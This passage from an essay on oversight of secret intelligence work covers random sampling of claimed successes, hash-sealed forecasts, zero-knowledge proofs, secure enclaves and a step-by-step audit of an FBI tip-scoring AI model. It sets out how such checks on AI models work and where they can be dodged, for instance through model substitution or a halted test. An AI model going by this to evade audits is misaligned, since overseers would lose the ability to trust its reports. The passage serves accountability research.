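Planted cases show what a system can do now. To check what an agency says its system has already done, the overseer can read a sample of the claimed successes, provided she picks them herself. The agency gives her a numbered list of every case it counts as a success. She then picks cases with a random-number generator, reads their files in full and decides whether each supports the claim.

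Suppose a reviewer draws 60 claims at random from the list and all of them hold up. If 5 per cent of the claims on the list were false, the chance of this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent, so she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent are false. In general, if all *n* claims in a sample hold up, the share of false claims on the list is probably below 3/*n*. The length of the list hardly matters, so a sample of 60 is about as informative about 100,000 claims as about 2,000. If one of the 60 proved false, she could be equally confident only that the share was below 7.7 per cent.

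The agency has to open only 60 files to the overseer, and the public needs to know only how many files the overseer drew and how many failed. This exposes the agency much less than releasing even one good case would.

The agency can still cheat when it compiles the list. It can leave out doubtful cases, which is harmless if officials claim only what is on the list but dishonest if they go on quoting a bigger number. It can also define success loosely. Sixty sound files prove very little if the agency counted every search of a suspect's name as a success, so the overseer has to agree on the definition before she sees the list. It also helps if two reviewers judge each file separately, because whether something "contributed to the investigation" is a matter of opinion.

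Random samples are much worse at finding missed threats. In the earlier example of 100,000 tips, only two of the 98,982 tips the tool did not flag were real. An overseer who read 3,000 of the unflagged tips at random would have a 94 per cent chance of seeing neither. Finding none would also be compatible with as many as 99 missed plots. She would do better to take most of her sample from tips that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are more likely, and to rely on planted cases for the rest.

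### Sealed predictions

A successful prediction is good evidence only if the forecaster made it before the event and couldn't have quietly dropped it if it had failed. Agencies can't publish most of their forecasts, but they can seal them with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text.

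Suppose an agency estimates a 70 per cent chance that a certain government will fall by 30 June. It writes this down, adds a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the resulting string. In July it gives the text and the number to a scorer with security clearance, who hashes them again. If the result matches the published string, the agency hasn't changed the text. The random number prevents outsiders from identifying the forecast by hashing a few million likely sentences and seeing which one matches.

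An agency could seal a hundred conflicting forecasts and open only those that came true. To prevent this, the overseer has to number the sealed forecasts and count every unopened one as a failure. An agency could also cheat by making vague forecasts, so the scorer should reject any that she couldn't mark as right or wrong.

If an agency gives a plot a 90 per cent chance of going ahead and police arrest the plotters because of that forecast, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. Rules can't fix this problem, so it is better to score predictions that the agency's warning doesn't affect, such as whether a search of a flat will find explosives.

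Scorers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. For example, a forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she says 100 per cent.

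A Canadian study shows that a government can publish its analysts' accuracy while keeping their forecasts secret. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put a numerical probability on each forecast in the internal versions of their reports, but left the numbers out of the finished ones. The internal versions served much the same purpose as cryptographically sealed forecasts. Most of the work was finding forecasts that anybody could score.

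| What was left after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts, leaving out explanations and "if X, then Y" | 2,315 |
| Those with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Those with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Those left after removing forecasts by teams and ones with missing data | 1,514 |

Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened. Both coded the same 50 forecasts as a check, and they agreed on 90 per cent.

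The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of the forecasts. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who gave every event the same average probability. They were also too cautious, and Mandel and Barnes's correction would move forecasts of 75 per cent to 90. Dropping vague forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, so the researchers put them back in two separate checks. The score worsened to 0.090 with the unclear outcomes included and to 0.097 with the unnumbered forecasts counted as 50 per cent, but both scores are still good.

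The public got the forecasting results, two examples with the sensitive details removed, and a dataset, the Government of Canada's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2020). The dataset includes each forecast's probability, outcome, difficulty and score, so an outsider can check the arithmetic without knowing which country a forecast concerned.

The 94 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because political situations usually stay as they are. One of the two published example forecasts put the chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months at 1 in 10. A fairer test would compare the analysts with a simple rule that always predicts no change. The forecasts show that scoring secret work is practical, but they were about politics in general, so they don't show that analysts can foresee attacks.

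A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), found the same mixture of accuracy and excessive caution, but only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts collected could be scored. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations still don't track their accuracy, and so don't know how good their forecasts are. An AI model that gives each tip a probability makes tracking accuracy much easier, because each probability is already a dated numerical forecast.

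### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers proposed a physical version for an old problem in arms control. Inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning its secret design. The usual proposal was an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and shows only yes or no. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argued in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make inspection equipment much more complex and hard to certify.

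An example with marbles makes their alternative easier to follow. Suppose a host has two closed cups and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number.

1. The host fills two buckets, each with 100 marbles minus the number in a cup.
2. The inspector tosses a coin to decide which bucket goes with which cup.
3. She empties each cup into its bucket, without seeing the cup's contents separately, and counts the total.

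If both totals are 100, she has learnt only that the cups match. A host whose cups hold 30 and 40 could prepare buckets of 70 and 60, but he would have to guess how she will pair them, and she would catch him half the time. His chance of passing ten rounds undetected is 1 in 1,024.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), readings from the warhead replace the cups, and detectors preloaded by the host replace the buckets. The authors calculated that the test could reliably detect whether someone had removed material from an object, while revealing no information about the object. But the inspector still needs a genuine warhead for comparison. Princeton University (2016) listed how to obtain and confirm one as a question the researchers had yet to answer.

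*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applies related methods to surveillance in criminal cases. American judges often keep their surveillance orders secret, and gag orders stop technology companies from telling the customers concerned. In the proposed system, judges, police and companies each publish commitments (seals like the ones described above) to what they have done. They then give zero-knowledge proofs that their actions were consistent. For example, police could prove that they had asked a company for no more accounts than the judge had approved.

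The courts could also publish totals without revealing their individual counts. Suppose three courts have approved 12, 30 and 7 orders. The first court picks three random numbers that add up to 12, such as 105, −61 and −32. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other courts, which do the same with their own counts. Each court then announces the sum of the three numbers it holds. These sums add up to 49, the correct total, and no court has told another its count. Frankle and colleagues found such methods efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary, and the courts could adjust how much information the proofs release.

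Similar calculations could help to measure effectiveness. The NSA often hid the origin of its Stellar Wind tips from other agencies. For tips like these, the NSA and the FBI could jointly compute how many had led to an investigation, without the NSA identifying its tips to agents or the FBI sharing its list of cases.

These proofs show that an agency's records are consistent with its commitments and with other people's records, but they can't stop an official from entering false information. They are most useful when people with different interests hold copies of the records. If police conceal an order, the company that received it may still have a record. But nobody outside the FBI has a copy of an agent's opinion that a tip was useful.

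With an AI model, the agency commits to the model's weights, scores a tip and produces a proof that those weights give that score for that tip. The overseer can check the proof without seeing the weights. The main obstacle is the computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof for a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. Proofs for long answers take far longer. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that a 2,000-token answer (perhaps 1,500 words) from a model nearly twice that size would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

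A tip-sorting model needs much less, because it only has to produce a score. Proofs for 4,000 tips, at 388 seconds each, would take 18 days. But if the agency first commits to all 4,000 scores, the overseer can ask for proofs of 60 picked at random, which would take about six and a half hours. If the agency had used a different model for 5 per cent of the tips, she would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the substitution.

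The 2026 paper also proposes a lighter method, in which the agency commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation and then reveals a few that the checker picks. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, and the checker can verify the revealed values in about 12 milliseconds. However, each proof also reveals some of the model's weights, and she can't directly check the parts she doesn't pick. That may be fine for a customer of a commercial AI service, but it is less suitable for a classified model.

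### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to look into. It can run a secret model on secret test questions, as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which let the chip sign messages in a way that others can check.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
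3. The chip signs a hash of all the software running in the enclave.
4. The model's owner and the tester each check that the hash matches the software they agreed on. If it does, the owner sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early trial that used no real secrets. Anthropic, an AI company, and the British government's AI Safety Institute tested an old public model on public biology questions, and the run took under two hours. In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) what they believe is the first such test with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a non-profit organisation that audits AI, tested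 a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on dangerous requests that had never been given to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own secret questions on the same model. The encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing cost. Legal agreements and code review took more effort.

The protection holds if the chip's manufacturer and the computer's operator don't work together against the tester. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the computers and provided the service that checked the chip's signature. Some of Google's code was also proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran alongside its questions. AVERI knowingly accepted these conditions. The trial is good evidence that the method is practical, but a tester who distrusted Google would want more assurance.

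Intelligence agencies are a harder case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. An overseer who tests an NSA model on the NSA's computers has to guard against that kind of state agency while it has the chip in its own building. She should therefore own the computer and keep it in her own secure room. The NSA would then have to trust the chip to protect its model from her, which is a much smaller risk.

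Whoever launches the enclave can switch it off, so an agency that expected to do badly could stop the test and blame a fault. It could also refuse the test. Beers and Toner note that the model's owner could reject any question in the trials they describe, and suggest that legislation may have to compel access.

Enclaves could be very useful when an agency buys its model from a company. The company may refuse to hand over its weights, the agency can't show the company real tips, and the overseer shouldn't show her test cases to either of them. An enclave could combine the weights, tips and test cases without anyone seeing the others' material.

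### Testing a tip-sorting model

Suppose the FBI uses a classified model to score 4,000 tips a day. The bureau says that examiners now open at least 85 per cent of credible threats to life within ten minutes, and the Justice Department's inspector general wants to check that claim.

1. **Agree on the claim.** She and the bureau write down what counts as a credible threat, when the ten minutes start and which results they will discard.
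2. **Seal the model.** The bureau hashes the model's weights, instructions and cut-off scores and gives her the string. Every update needs a new one.
3. **Seal the log.** Each night the bureau hashes every tip's record, including its score and when an examiner opened it. It then hashes the hashes in pairs until one string is left, and sends her that. If anybody changes a record later, the string won't match. The bureau can prove that any one record belongs to a day's log by supplying about 12 other hashes.
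4. **Plant tips.** Her staff write 200 credible threats and 200 harmless tips that resemble them, because a model that flagged everything would catch all the threats. Over four weeks they send in about 14 a day, by phone, through the website and through technology companies that have agreed to help. A duty officer knows which tips are fake and stops any referral before police knock on somebody's door.
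5. **Draw real tips.** She picks 60 real tips from the sealed logs, using a random number that nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a public lottery.
6. **Run them again.** On her own computer, she checks that the model matches its seal and scores the 60 tips again. The same language model can give slightly different results each time, so she allows a small difference that she and the bureau agreed on earlier. Larger differences suggest that another model produced the original scores.

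If examiners opened 180 of the 200 planted threats within ten minutes, the true share of such tips opened that quickly is probably between 85 and 94 per cent, which supports the bureau's claim. The log also shows how long each tip would have waited in order of arrival. If the queue was so short that examiners would have opened 150 of the planted threats in time without the model, the model accounts for only 30 of the 180.

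The bureau could reasonably object to publishing a figure of 90 per cent, because a plotter could use it to estimate his chances. The inspector general can instead publish the date, the number of planted tips, whether the bureau met the 85 per cent mark, and a hash of her full report. Once the bureau retires the model, she can release a version of the report and show a cleared reader that the original hasn't changed. The hash also makes it harder for a department to bury the report, because everybody knows the report exists.

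How much of this she can do depends on her access.

| What the inspector general can see | What she can do |
|---|---|
| Full records | All six steps |
| Selected case files | Plant tips, and count any that the bureau has no record of opening as missed. Check that the files match the sealed log. She can't estimate how often the model is wrong about real tips |
| Briefings only | Keep the seals and ask for figures. If anybody opens the records later, she can prove that a briefing was wrong |
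| Public statements only | Note the dates and strings that the bureau publishes, and check them against anything it releases later |

Planted tips work fairly well as a test even when the bureau chooses which files to show an outside evaluator. She wrote the tips and knows how many there were, so she can tell if any are missing from the files.

### How far a good score goes

The 200 planted threats include only those that the test's designers thought of. GAO found that the TSA office responsible for testing screeners chose its scenarios largely by professional judgement, without using the agency's assessment of the most likely threats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI treaties. Inspectors may be able to confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit on a test, but they need a separate analysis to show that the test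 addresses the real danger.

The inspector general can partly check whether the invented threats are too easy by mixing in disguised real threats from closed cases that the model didn't learn about in training. If the model catches 95 per cent of the invented threats but only 70 per cent of the real ones, the invented ones were too easy. But a new kind of plot won't resemble either group.

She also can't be sure that the model she tested is the one in use everywhere. Rerunning 60 tips would probably show whether another model had scored some of the tips in the log, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared model scoring social-media posts in another office. Baker and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers and staff interviews to find undeclared uses of AI. An inspector general can question staff, so she is well placed to do the same.

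None of these tests can show that a detection prevented an attack, because there is no plotter behind a planted tip. In the 2015 airport tests, screeners missed 95 per cent of the planted items, but that figure doesn't show whether any real attacker tried to get through. If nobody did, perfect screeners would have caught no more bombs than the ones on duty. Screeners may also have prevented an attack if somebody turned back because he expected a search, but no count of detections would include it.
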